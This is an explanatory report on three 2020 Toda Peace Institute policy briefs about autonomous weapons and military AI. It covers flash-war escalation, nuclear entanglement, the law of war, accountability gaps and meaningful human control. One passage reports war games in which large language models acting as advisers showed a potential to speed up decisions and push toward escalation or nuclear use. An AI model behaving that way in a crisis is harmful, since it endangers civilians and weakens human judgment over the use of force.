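# Toda Peace Institute policy briefs on autonomous weapons and military AI

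## What did the Toda Peace Institute publish on autonomous weapons, and who wrote it?

The Toda Peace Institute, a peace research institute in Tokyo, commissions research, holds workshops and publishes a numbered series of policy briefs, which are short papers for officials, scholars and civil society groups. Three briefs from the late summer and autumn of 2020 discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, though none of the briefs is solely about them. Kane and Mayhew (2020), in *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, treated them as one of several new pressures on nuclear treaties. A month later, Altmann (2020), in *Technology, Arms Control and World Order*, listed them among many military technologies that he thought would make the world less stable. Kawai (2020), in *Emerging Technologies Challenge International Humanitarian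 Law*, discussed them as a question about the law of war.

### The institute and Soka Gakkai International

Daisaku Ikeda (1928–2023) established the institute on 11 February 1996, according to the Toda Peace Institute's *History*. Ikeda was president of Soka Gakkai International (SGI), a lay Buddhist movement. He named the institute the Toda Institute for Global Peace and Policy Research after his mentor Josei Toda (1900–58), an educator whom Japan's military government arrested in 1943 under its Peace Preservation Law. In September 1957 Toda called for the abolition of nuclear weapons before 50,000 young people at a stadium in Yokohama. Urbain's *Toward a World Free from Misery*, an essay on SGI's website, gives the same founder and date for the institute.

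The Toda Peace Institute's *About Us* describes the institute as independent and nonpartisan, but the institute has close personal ties to SGI. Kawai, one of the 2020 authors, had run SGI's work on peace and human rights. Kevin Clements, a peace scholar at the University of Otago in New Zealand, was the institute's director from 2017 to 2025, according to its *Kevin Clements*, and all three briefs appeared in that period. He had also been Ikeda's partner in a 2014 dialogue, in which Ikeda warned that robotic weapons would kill "with no possibility of pangs of conscience or remorse".

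In 2018, SGI joined Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups that campaigns to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a statement of 23 July 2026, SGI called for a treaty with a complete ban on systems designed to select and engage human beings as targets. Whether the institute shares that position is a separate question that depends partly on what it has chosen to sign.

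### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Kawai takes his definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva organisation that promotes respect for the law of war. In a 2016 paper for states, the ICRC described a weapon system "with autonomy in its critical functions". Those functions are selecting a target (including searching for, identifying and tracking it) and attacking it (including damaging, neutralising or destroying it). A system that does both without human intervention meets the definition, however simple its software. The usual term in UN documents is "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

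In Altmann's more technical account, a control program analyses the sensor data after activation, looks for possible targets, classifies them and attacks the ones it has selected. In 2020 he thought no weapon could yet do this for long periods in complex surroundings. He regarded defensive systems with an automatic mode, and longer-range missiles that recognise targets, only as precursors. Some of these seem to qualify already under the ICRC's wording, since nobody picks the individual target once the automatic mode is running. Disagreement about whether autonomous weapons exist may therefore be partly about how to define them. Kane and Mayhew complain that states do not share a definition of "autonomous".

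Kawai discusses remotely controlled drones alongside autonomous weapons, but distinguishes them because a human operator, perhaps far from the battlefield, controls a drone's attack, so investigators can in principle trace who was responsible. Remotely controlled drones are also far more common. Kawai cites research by the think tank New America, which found that 12 states were believed to have carried out lethal strikes with armed drones between 2001 and 2019.

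The broader term "military AI" also covers AI that is not built into a weapon. Altmann's examples include logistics, and software that finds patterns in data from many sensors or simulates what an enemy might do. The software advises a commander, who makes the decision. Altmann did not expect this arrangement to be permanent, because AI could later move from supporting decisions to making them.

International humanitarian law limits how armed forces may fight and whom and what they may attack. Kawai starts from two rules that the International Court of Justice called "cardinal" in 1996: fighters must distinguish civilians from combatants, and they must not cause combatants unnecessary suffering. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with protocols on particular weapons, including booby traps, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its member states have discussed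 autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 and decide by consensus. According to *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the CCW is still the leading forum, though other processes are gaining ground.

### Three briefs and four authors

Policy Brief No. 86, which Kane and Mayhew published with the institute in August 2020, is mainly about nuclear weapons. They trace US–Russian arms control from the Cuban Missile Crisis to the troubles of New START, the last treaty then limiting the two arsenals, and consider why China did not want to join. A five-paragraph subsection on autonomous weapons follows a longer one on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems. In it, they describe how states are split over a ban and ask whether the innovator or the programmer would be responsible for civilians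 killed by such a weapon. They insist on meaningful human control over the use of force, but acknowledge that "meaningful human control" has no agreed definition.

The Development and Peace Foundation, a German organisation, had published the text before August as the first 2020 issue of its series *Global Governance Spotlight*. The authors were writing a short survey of arms control and had little room for any one technology, which helps to explain the proportions.

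Kane is a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs who spent 35 years at the United Nations in political affairs, peacekeeping and management. In 2020 she was a senior fellow at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), where Mayhew was a research associate. He had studied non-proliferation in Monterey and Moscow and interned at the International Atomic Energy Agency. Their author notes list no technical work on AI, and they write about autonomous weapons as diplomats summarizing the debate. Their tally of governments for and against a ban, for example, comes from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which supports a ban. According to VCDNP's *Angela Kane on AI* (2020), Kane spoke that October at a Goethe Institut seminar on AI and peace, where she cited a finding that 61% of adults across 26 countries opposed the use of autonomous weapons.

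Altmann's No. 89 followed in September. He covers ten fields of military research and development, including missile defence, hypersonic missiles, gene editing and the physical enhancement of soldiers. Autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence are separate fields, and he gives each about a page. His concern throughout is that several of these technologies, used together, would leave governments and commanders too little time to check whether an attack is real. He proposes preventive arms control, in which states agree on limits before they deploy a weapon.

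Altmann is a physicist and peace researcher at TU Dortmund University who has studied technical problems of disarmament since 1985, including experiments with acoustic and seismic sensors that could help monitor agreements. Of the four authors, he shows the longest record of work on the weapons themselves. He cites his 2017 article with Frank Sauer on autonomous weapons and strategic stability, and a 2013 paper with Mark Gubrud, for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, on how to check compliance with a treaty. He had therefore been thinking about a ban for at least seven years when he wrote the brief, which is best read as the work of an expert with a settled view.

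Altmann says the brief builds on his article "New Military Technologies: Dangers for International Security and Peace", published earlier in 2020 in the journal *Sicherheit & Frieden*, and he refers readers to it for more references. His table of weapon speeds and arrival times also comes from that article. The two make mostly the same argument, so citing both adds little independent support.

In No. 95, from October 2020, Kawai asks whether international humanitarian law can still protect civilians, combatants and the environment as weapons change. He covers information technology, biotechnology and nanotechnology. Autonomous weapons fall under the first, but he gives about as much space to "super soldiers" with altered bodies and to nano-weapons, some of which he calls speculative. He is the most tentative of the four. Much of the brief, subtitled "Mapping the Issues", consists of questions,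 and he warns against being too alarmist about fully autonomous weapons.

Kawai had been the institute's research fellow for emerging technologies, peace and security since October 2019. Before that he was Director of Peace and Human Rights at SGI and director of the Soka Gakkai Peace Committee. He had worked for the abolition of nuclear weapons since the early 1990s and had taken part in the 2017 conferences that negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. His author note also mentions international conferences on autonomous weapons. In the brief, he argues that civil society belongs in security policy and includes the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots among his examples. He does not mention there that SGI was by then a member of the campaign, although the note at the end gives his SGI career in full.

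### Whose positions are these?

The 2020 briefs carry no notice about whose views they contain, but later ones do. *Building Mutual Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula Through Stable Coexistence* (Aum, 2025) carries a notice that the views are the author's alone and do not necessarily reflect those of the Toda Peace Institute. *Curated expert opinion on intractable contemporary issues*, the page for the institute's commentary series *Global Outlook*, has a similar notice.

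The missing notice does not imply an endorsement. Kane and Mayhew speak for themselves when they write near the end, "We are both internationalists", and their text came from another publisher. Altmann also writes in the first person when he defends himself against the charge of utopianism. Kawai's case is less clear because his job at the institute covered autonomous weapons, but he wrote under his own name and took few firm positions.

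The series takes no single position on military technology. The Toda Peace Institute's *Policy Briefs Books Journals* summarises Tom Sauer's report No. 204 (December 2024) as suggesting that modern conventional weapons, including hypersonic missiles, might deter well enough to replace nuclear weapons eventually. Altmann, by contrast, wanted hypersonic missiles withdrawn and feared that faster, more precise conventional weapons would draw nuclear forces into a conventional war.

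The Toda Peace Institute sometimes takes positions in its own name. It announced on its *Events* page for November 2026 that it had joined more than 200 organisations in a statement asking the US Congress to prevent the use of nuclear weapons against Iran. Its director, Stein Tønnesson, and Clements signed. The institute was more reserved about autonomous weapons in August 2026, when it summarised SGI's July statement, quoted Ikeda and the Pope, and gave a link. The item came closest to approval when it referred to SGI's "strong argument" for a shift in perspective, but it did not add the institute's name to the demand for a treaty.

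### Later work and reception

Sauer's report covers emerging technologies in general and their effect on nuclear deterrence. The more direct successor to the 2020 briefs is report No. 266 of January 2026, *Nuclear Futures*, in which Foedit (2026) summarised a two-day conference that the institute convened with the Centre on Conflict, Development, and Peacebuilding. In a session on new technologies and nuclear weapons, one speaker thought that public debate exaggerates the immediate dangers of AI and overlooks subtler ones. In the speaker's example, a state already close to a bomb could use AI models, together with 3-D printing and precision engineering, to finish sooner and with less risk of detection. AI might also help inspectors, for instance by combining satellite images with other data. The summary does not discuss autonomous weapons.

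The views are even harder to attribute. The participants met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not identify who said it. Foedit, a doctoral student and research assistant at the partner centre, then published the summary under the usual notice that the views are the author's alone. Readers can learn which ideas were raised, but cannot check a speaker's expertise or tell how many others agreed.

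In its work on civilian AI, the institute is helping to develop the technology and its uses, whereas its authors who write about military AI are mostly trying to restrain it. In July 2026 it held a workshop in Tokyo with Metagov on digital tools for public deliberation, as part of a programme that Lisa Schirch leads. People from 14 countries and regions discussed how software can translate between languages, analyse large numbers of opinions and show where citizens agree. They also worried about dependence on outside companies and about token participation. The institute's list of planned results includes papers on AI-assisted democracy in Asia and a handbook for civil society groups.

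Republication is the clearest sign of how the 2020 arguments spread. Kane and Mayhew's text reached readers through the German foundation and again through Tokyo, and Altmann's argument had an academic audience before it became a brief. SGI's 2026 statement draws on Ikeda's writings, the ICRC and Pope Leo XIV. It does not mention Kawai's brief, even though he has a past at SGI, or the other two. Foedit does not mention the three briefs either. These omissions are thin evidence and don't show how many diplomats, scholars or campaigners read or cited the briefs elsewhere. SGI and Kawai both insist on human responsibility for the use of force, but similar wording would not prove that he influenced SGI, since Ikeda had warned about robotic weapons six years before Kawai's brief appeared.

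## Why might autonomous weapons and military AI make war more likely?

Altmann starts with the reasons armed forces want autonomous weapons. Such a weapon needs no radio link, so an enemy has no signal to detect or jam. It can react faster than a remotely controlled drone because it does not have to send data to a distant operator and wait for a command. Altmann also counts the operators' safety as an advantage. He weighs these advantages against a loss of control over events on the battlefield and the danger that an enemy hacks the system.

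He thought armed forces would value autonomous weapons mainly for fighting a competent adversary. He therefore expected a much faster arms race than the existing one in remotely controlled drones, because a government that faces autonomous weapons has a strong incentive to deploy its own.

If two such fleets were close together, missiles would cross the gap in seconds, and a fleet that waited to confirm an attack could lose its launchers before it fired. Each side would therefore program its systems to shoot back at the first sign of an attack. If a sensor on one side then mistook a flash of sunlight for a launch, that fleet would fire, and the other would detect a real attack and fire back. Altmann calls this kind of war, which neither government has chosen, a "flash war". Swarms that attack from many sides would add to the pressure, because they could overwhelm a defence and so make a surprise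 attack more tempting.

### How much time a person would have

The argument depends on missile flight times. In Altmann's table, a missile fired from 10 km away takes 20 seconds to arrive at 0.5 km/s and about 7 seconds at 1.5 km/s. If a person controls the defending weapon remotely, the signals to the operator and back use up a few of those seconds. If they take three, the operator has 17 seconds against the slower missile and about 4 against the faster one. In 4 seconds, a trained person might approve or stop a response that software had already prepared, but could not check a second sensor or call a superior. An autonomous fleet would save the three seconds, which are nearly half of the warning time in the faster case. A side that keeps its operators is therefore at a real disadvantage, which feeds the arms race.

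A subsonic cruise missile fired from 1,500 km away takes about 80 minutes to arrive, 240 times as long as the slower short-range missile. Officers who saw the launch could compare radar and satellite data, wake the head of government and telephone the other side. A hypersonic cruise missile would make the same flight in 9 to 15 minutes. All of these times are upper limits on how long defenders have to react, because they can react only once they detect the missile.

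However, the two cases differ in stakes as well as time. Losing some drones to a missile fired from 10 km away is not a national emergency, and a government could accept the loss and take an hour to decide how to respond. Altmann's reasoning is most convincing for the first exchange of fire between machines. For that to grow into a war between states, the shooting would have to continue after people had time to stop it, or leaders would have to mistake it for a deliberate attack. The brief includes little about how the shooting would spread or end.

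### Nuclear forces and early warning

Altmann argues that a conflict could grow into a larger war through what he calls conventional-nuclear entanglement. Fast, precise conventional missiles and autonomous weapons could attack nuclear weapons or the systems that command them. A country under such an attack might fear losing its whole arsenal, and in a crisis it would have reason to strike first or to launch on warning, before the incoming weapons land. AI could have a similar effect without any attack. If it analyzed sensor data and revealed where submarines and mobile missiles hide, their owner could no longer count on retaliating.

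He also expected AI to help give early warning, judge what kind of attack was coming and prepare a counterattack. In principle, a government could let it decide whether to launch. His main technical doubt was about training. A game-playing program can practise over millions of rounds under fixed rules, but armed forces have few real battles to learn from. They must rely heavily on simulated ones, and nobody can be sure that a real conflict would develop in the same way.

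The shortage of data has probably eased for ordinary combat. Ukraine now tries to combine as much battlefield data as it can, according to The Strategist, a site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. But data from one war may not help much in another. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, by Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), describes how performance can fall sharply outside the conditions a system was trained on, so that a model trained in forests might misidentify vehicles in a desert. The shortage remains for nuclear crises. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI report by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), points out that there have been few of them.

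The institute returned to nuclear stability in July 2022 with Policy Brief No. 133, *Mapping The Emerging Strategic Stability And Arms Control Landscape* (Futter, 2022). The brief identifies three military tasks that new technology is changing: finding and destroying an opponent's nuclear weapons, attacking its nuclear command systems, and intercepting its missiles. Progress in any of them makes nuclear states less certain that their forces would survive. Futter argues that political decisions about technology matter more than the technology itself.

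Altmann probably wouldn't object to that, but Futter also sees a hopeful possibility that Altmann's brief doesn't mention. If nuclear forces become easier to destroy, some governments may decide they are no longer worth keeping, and non-nuclear weapons might take over some of their tasks. Altmann treats the same vulnerability as a reason to fire first. Both effects could occur, since a crisis lasts days and deciding to give up an arsenal would take years.

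At the Geneva conference of 30–31 October 2025, unnamed speakers discussed some of the same issues. Two worries in Foedit's summary are that AI, cyber capabilities and space systems affect one another, so nobody can assess the danger of any one alone, and that states in a race may deploy systems before fully testing them. One speaker said that debate exaggerates AI's immediate dangers in the building of nuclear weapons, but this does not answer Altmann's argument about speed.

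### The arms race and preventive arms control

Altmann calls the United States a main driver of the race in military technology, and possibly the main one. According to figures he published in 2020, mostly for 2018, the United States spent around $70 billion a year on military research and development, Russia $4–5 billion, the United Kingdom $2.4 billion and France $1.3 billion. China published no figure, so he estimated $13–25 billion by assuming that research took 5–10% of its military budget. By his account, the United States had about 38% of the world's military spending but nearly two thirds of its spending on military research. The research share is less certain because any world total must either leave out China or include a guess for it.

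In his view, the United States seeks superiority over any adversary, Russia and China follow its example and catch up within a few years, and everyone then has better weapons and less time to decide. He hoped that Russia and China would also show restraint if the United States stopped seeking superiority. As a precedent, he cites the 1985 statement in which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that their countries would not seek military superiority. That agreement involved only two powers, and he offers no comparable evidence about China.

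Some later events fit Altmann's account. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026), a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, describes a January 2026 US strategy for an "AI-first" fighting force. A month later the Pentagon ended its cooperation with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let its technology be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But Creutz also cites experts who believe that China is developing autonomous weapons four or five times faster than the United States. Ukraine and Russia have wanted more autonomy because of jamming on their front line, regardless of US policy. Altmann's claim that rivals match each other has held up better than his emphasis on the United States.

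The arms race may not depend on AI weapons working well. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that policymakers who cannot tell how effective these weapons will be may overestimate them to avoid investing too little, and may look for conflicts in which to test them.

Altmann's remedy is preventive arms control. Before a technology that armed forces might use is deployed, researchers would assess whether it would undermine arms control or the law of war, set off an arms race, unsettle relations between rivals, or harm people, society or the environment even in peacetime. If so, states would negotiate limits or a ban. Preventing war has the highest priority, and Altmann wanted above all to lengthen the time for warning and decision. He finds preventive elements in the nuclear test treaties, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the defunct Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but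 concedes that none of this slowed military technology in general. For autonomous weapons he wanted a ban, probably negotiated outside the CCW.

One Geneva speaker suggested checking observable behaviour and its effects instead of trying to police research. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, gives a practical reason for this: satellites can see missile silos, but an inspector cannot tell what a computer does without seeing its code. Su and colleagues suggest, as a model, the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which set rules for how ships and aircraft should behave when they met. A similar rule could keep autonomous aircraft at a distance from an opponent's. At 100 km instead of 10, Altmann's faster missile would take 67 seconds to arrive instead of 7.

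The same speaker proposed "clubs" of states that control access to chips, computing power and space launches, with private companies taking part in the regulation. Such a club might slow the development of large AI models but would probably do little about small drones. A Ukrainian company sells a navigation module for $50 to $100, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*.

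### Autonomous weapons in use since 2020

When Altmann wrote, he knew of no weapon that could operate autonomously for long in complex surroundings. Since then, most of the evidence has come from Ukraine, and most of it concerns drones that are only partly autonomous, because a person still selects the target. Software then guides the drone over the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the radio link. According to The Decoder, researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, found that this raised hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, so that one or two drones could often achieve what had taken eight or nine. The advantage Altmann expected from not needing a radio link is therefore real.

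CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes full autonomy as an aspiration and human oversight as still critical in decisions to attack. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone developer in Ukraine's National Guard known as "Walrus" thought that both armies already had the capability but were not using it widely. He expected that to change within 18 months.

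In May 2026 Creutz still considered it unclear whether a fully autonomous weapon had killed anyone. The best-known candidate had been a Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya in 2020, and governments and manufacturers have been unwilling to say whether such cases count. In June a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, told *New Scientist* about a 2024 test in which Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front in a fully autonomous "Terminator Mode", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Pilots who later flew other drones over the area counted the victims as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The account depends on the word of a drone maker speaking at an event that Ukraine's embassy hosted. Two months later Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated it as unconfirmed.

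There is better evidence that Ukraine intends to buy such weapons. Its defence ministry and Brave1, a government-backed technology programme, tested drones that find and strike moving ground targets on their own. Six of seven companies passed, and their systems were recommended for purchase, according to OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

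Altmann's 2020 statement is thus out of date for short battlefield attacks. It may still hold for long independent missions, which none of these accounts describes. The change matters a good deal for preventive arms control, because the time for agreeing on limits before deployment is running out or has already passed.

### Evidence on escalation

The war in Ukraine cannot show whether autonomous weapons start wars, because Russia and Ukraine were already fighting when the drones arrived. It also hasn't tested Altmann's idea of a flash war, in which two fleets have instructions to return each other's fire. The drones reported in Ukraine hunt soldiers and vehicles, and there is no known case of two fleets facing each other with such instructions.

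There is more evidence for his fear for nuclear forces. Su and colleagues report that in 2024 and 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used AI-guided drones to damage Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers. These are parts of Russia's nuclear arsenal and its warning system. Russia did not respond with a nuclear weapon, and Foedit's report describes the barrier between conventional and nuclear war as intact, although a participant warned against assuming that leaders would rule out nuclear use. The lack of escalation after a few attacks is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that another attack would be safe.

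The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the closest real case to Altmann's calculations. India fired supersonic BrahMos missiles with AI-based guidance, and one strike hit an air base in Rawalpindi near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. At 1 km/s, a speed within Altmann's range for supersonic missiles, a missile travels only 30 to 45 km in that time. The fighting ended in a ceasefire. The danger came from the missile's speed and the short distance, and a missile without AI would have left Pakistan just as little time. Su and colleagues see the episode as a strong incentive for Pakistan to automate more of its response, as Altmann feared.

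Simulations of AI advisers also suggest that military AI could make war more likely, but they don't cover fleets of drones exchanging fire. Su and colleagues cite several studies and war games in which large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, showed a potential to speed up decisions and contribute to escalation or nuclear use. One of the studies dates from June 2024, and newer models, which are far more advanced, might behave differently. The results are a reason for caution about AI advisers in a crisis.

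### Could better information prevent an accidental war?

Altmann allows that AI might make accidental nuclear war less likely, since leaders with more information could make better decisions. Su and colleagues describe how software that processes warning data faster could detect an attack, or rule one out, sooner and so leave leaders more time to think. AI might also help resolve contradictory signals.

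Faster processing would not have helped in two past false alarms unless the software had also had an independent way to check its data. In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an operational US warning computer, which then reported a Soviet attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have treated the attack as real, because the tape contained realistic data for every sensor. Finding the mistake took a person who could look beyond the sensors. In 1983, a partly automated Soviet system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false.

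Leaders could use the minutes they gain from AI to think or to strike sooner, and in wartime the pressure is to strike. The Strategist quoted Danylo Tsvok, the head of Ukraine's new military AI centre, as saying, "In modern warfare, the advantage goes to whoever makes decisions faster." In March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces told Congress that AI was now "integral" to his command's data analysis, according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026). Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, also fears that the Pentagon's plan to join conventional and nuclear command systems could make a cyberattack on the conventional systems look like an attack on the nuclear ones.

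AI's effect on the danger of a false alarm depends partly on what nuclear weapons a country has. Leaders of a country with missiles in fixed silos may feel that they must launch them on warning or lose them. If the country's forces could survive a first strike, its leaders could wait to see whether the alarm was real. Kimball argues that nuclear states should give up plans for prompt retaliation and keep any AI used for early warning physically disconnected from the authority to launch.

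## Can existing law keep people in control and accountable?

Autonomous weapons could kill the wrong people in a war even if they never start one. Kawai's brief deals with that danger and with who is responsible when the law fails to prevent it.

The rules of distinction and unnecessary suffering also determine whether a weapon is lawful at all. A weapon that by its nature cannot comply with them is an unlawful "means of warfare", and armed forces may not use it anywhere. Any other weapon is lawful, but the law still regulates "methods of warfare", the ways armed forces use it. For example, shooting a civilian with a rifle is an unlawful method even though the rifle is a lawful means.

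Autonomy has little to do with unnecessary suffering, because a drone that finds its own targets can carry the same explosive as a remotely piloted one and cause the same wounds. Distinction is the harder test. Software that recognises tanks might be good enough in an empty desert but not in a village full of tractors. The weapon would then be lawful in itself, but using it in the village would not be. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), Schmitt accused Human Rights Watch of blurring this difference in its report *Losing Humanity*. He has a point about existing law, since few autonomous weapons would fail Kawai's two rules everywhere, but that doesn't settle whether states should add a new rule.

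An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. Under the rule of proportionality, the harm that attackers expect to cause to civilians must not be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions by verifying the target, estimating the harm to civilians, and choosing weapons and tactics with that harm in mind. No formula defines "excessive", so a commander who wants to bomb a bridge has to weigh its military value at the time against the harm to people likely to be on it. With an autonomous weapon, the commander may have to do this hours before the attack, without knowing which target the software will choose. Altmann doubts that an algorithm can comply with the law of war, but he discusses this in only one sentence.

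Kawai also sees a conceptual problem in the law, which assumes that human combatants use weapons against other combatants. States are liable for violations, and courts can convict individual combatants of war crimes. In 2019, the states discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva agreed that humans cannot transfer accountability to machines. But if software picks the target, it is unclear which human made the choice.

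### One strike with two kinds of weapon

Even without autonomous weapons, a missile can kill civilians when no fighter is nearby. Kawai cites a 2019 US drone strike that killed 30 pine nut farm workers in Afghanistan.

If a remotely piloted drone fired the missile, an operator watched the lorry on a screen and decided to shoot, perhaps on a commander's order. Investigators can ask for the video, the radio log and the order. An operator who knew the passengers were civilians committed a war crime. A commander is also responsible if he knew or should have known his subordinates would commit the crime and did nothing to prevent or punish it. The programmer bears little responsibility, because the software helped fly the aircraft but did not choose the lorry. The state owes compensation. But if the operator honestly mistook the workers for fighters, there may be no crime, and the families can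 only bring a claim against the state.

Now suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to patrol 20 km of the same road for two hours and attack military vehicles. The software mistakes the lorry for a troop carrier, and nobody looks at the lorry before the missile hits it.

The operator switched on the weapon but did not choose the lorry as its target. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) accepts that a court could probably convict an operator who meant to kill unlawfully. Without such intent, prosecutors might treat the operator as the machine's commander, but this works badly because the operator could seldom foresee a particular mistake in time to prevent it and cannot punish a machine afterwards. The human commander is more exposed to prosecution because he chose the road, the hours and the weapon. If he knew that farm workers used the road at harvest time, prosecutors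 could argue that he ignored his duty to take precautions. If the weapon had done well in tests and the road was normally empty, they would have little basis for a case.

The programmer may have finished work years earlier in another country. Human Rights Watch says US law generally shields a defence contractor from civil claims over a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of. It also quotes the ethicist Robert Sparrow, who compared blaming programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The state is still liable, but the families would have to show that the attack broke the law, which is difficult if even the engineers cannot explain why the software chose the lorry.

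Existing law starts with the commander and the state. Kane and Mayhew, who asked about the innovator and the programmer, mention neither. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) insist in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that commanders remain responsible however autonomous the weapon is. That duty remains, but Human Rights Watch is right that a commander's guilt would often be hard to prove. A drone operator's honest mistake may also go unpunished, so autonomous weapons would widen an existing gap in accountability.

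### The Martens Clause and Article 36 reviews

Kawai finds two safeguards for weapons that the drafters of existing law did not foresee, both in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. One is the Martens Clause. Where no treaty covers a case, it keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". Kawai values the clause because it helps prevent legal gaps and links law to ethics. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of addressing rapid change in military technology. The court also regarded it as an expression of customary law, so states outside the protocol cannot simply ignore it.

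The clause is less useful for deciding a particular case, because there is no agreed way to establish what public conscience dictates. The poll Kane cited in 2020, which found a majority against autonomous weapons, is some evidence, but a court would still have to decide whether such a majority creates a legal duty. In the same 1996 opinion, the judges could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. Since the clause did not settle that question, it is unlikely on its own to keep armies from using a drone.

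Article 36 is more concrete because it requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A good review of the weapon in the example might approve it for open country but rule it out for roads that farm workers use.

However, the United States, India, Pakistan and Israel were not among the 174 parties to the protocol that Kawai counted in 2020. The basic rules of war still bind them as customary law. Assaad and Dorsey think the duty to review weapons arguably binds them too, though they acknowledge that scholars debate this. Even if they are right, each state interprets the duty for itself, as Kawai points out, so the government that wants a weapon also decides whether it is legal.

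AI makes a single review less reliable. Assaad and Dorsey describe how software that learns can change after deployment, and how its users can change its purpose. Project Maven, a US system, began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators later used it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey suggest continuous or repeated reviews. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, adds that simulations and field tests give only a partial picture of how an AI system fails, and that reviewers often cannot trace how it reached a result.

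Kawai argues that legal remedies mostly come after the harm, since courts deal with cases that have already occurred and states typically pay compensation once people are dead or injured. With a new technology, the scale of the damage may be extremely difficult to predict, so he asks whether states should regulate some weapons before any harm appears. His criticism applies better to courts than to the rest of the law. Article 36 reviews and precautions both come before an attack, and fear of prosecution may restrain a commander. But the armed forces that want to use the weapon are responsible for the reviews and precautions.

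### What would count as meaningful human control?

Kane and Mayhew insist on meaningful human control despite the lack of an agreed definition, but they don't define it themselves or say what would satisfy the demand. Altmann expects human control to weaken as decisions get faster, but he sets no minimum level for it where he discusses autonomous weapons and AI. Kawai never uses the phrase "meaningful human control". The Geneva principle he quotes is about human responsibility, which differs from control because a state could hold a commander responsible for a weapon the commander couldn't control.

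Human Rights Watch suggests that treaty rules could require operators to understand how the weapon works and be able to intervene. The rules could also require the weapon to be predictable and reliable, and limit the area and time in which it operates and the types of target it can attack.

The weapon on the farm road would meet part of this standard, because the commander limited it to 20 km, two hours and military vehicles. But if it flew without a radio link, as autonomous weapons can, nobody could have called it off. Human Rights Watch doesn't say how large an area is too large, or whether tight limits could make up for the lack of a radio link, so two lawyers could read its list and disagree about whether this commander had meaningful control.

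Jovana Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), objects that the phrase is vague. According to PRIO's *What kinds of human involvement are necessary* (2025), she wants policymakers to state why they want humans involved, what kind of involvement they seek and what a policy governs. The reason for involving humans determines what they need. To prevent mistakes, an officer needs a clear view of the lorry and time to study it. To be held accountable fairly, the officer also needs the authority to refuse and a record of the decision. An officer could have that authority and record without a clear view of the lorry.

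Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, also wants governments to specify what humans are there to do and to assign each task to particular people. But she mainly argues that armed forces have been defining human control through their practices for decades and, without anyone planning it, have come to accept a reduced form of control.

Bode's oldest evidence comes from air defence systems, which 89 states operate. Since the 1960s, designers have increasingly automated these systems because operators were too slow against low-flying missiles. Operators now mostly supervise, and they may have little to do for long periods and then only seconds to approve an attack, using a system they do not fully understand. Bode links such problems to the shooting down of three airliners between 1988 and 2020 and to two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. These cases are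 good evidence that having a person at the console is not enough. But they were all failures, so they cannot show how often operators caught mistakes.

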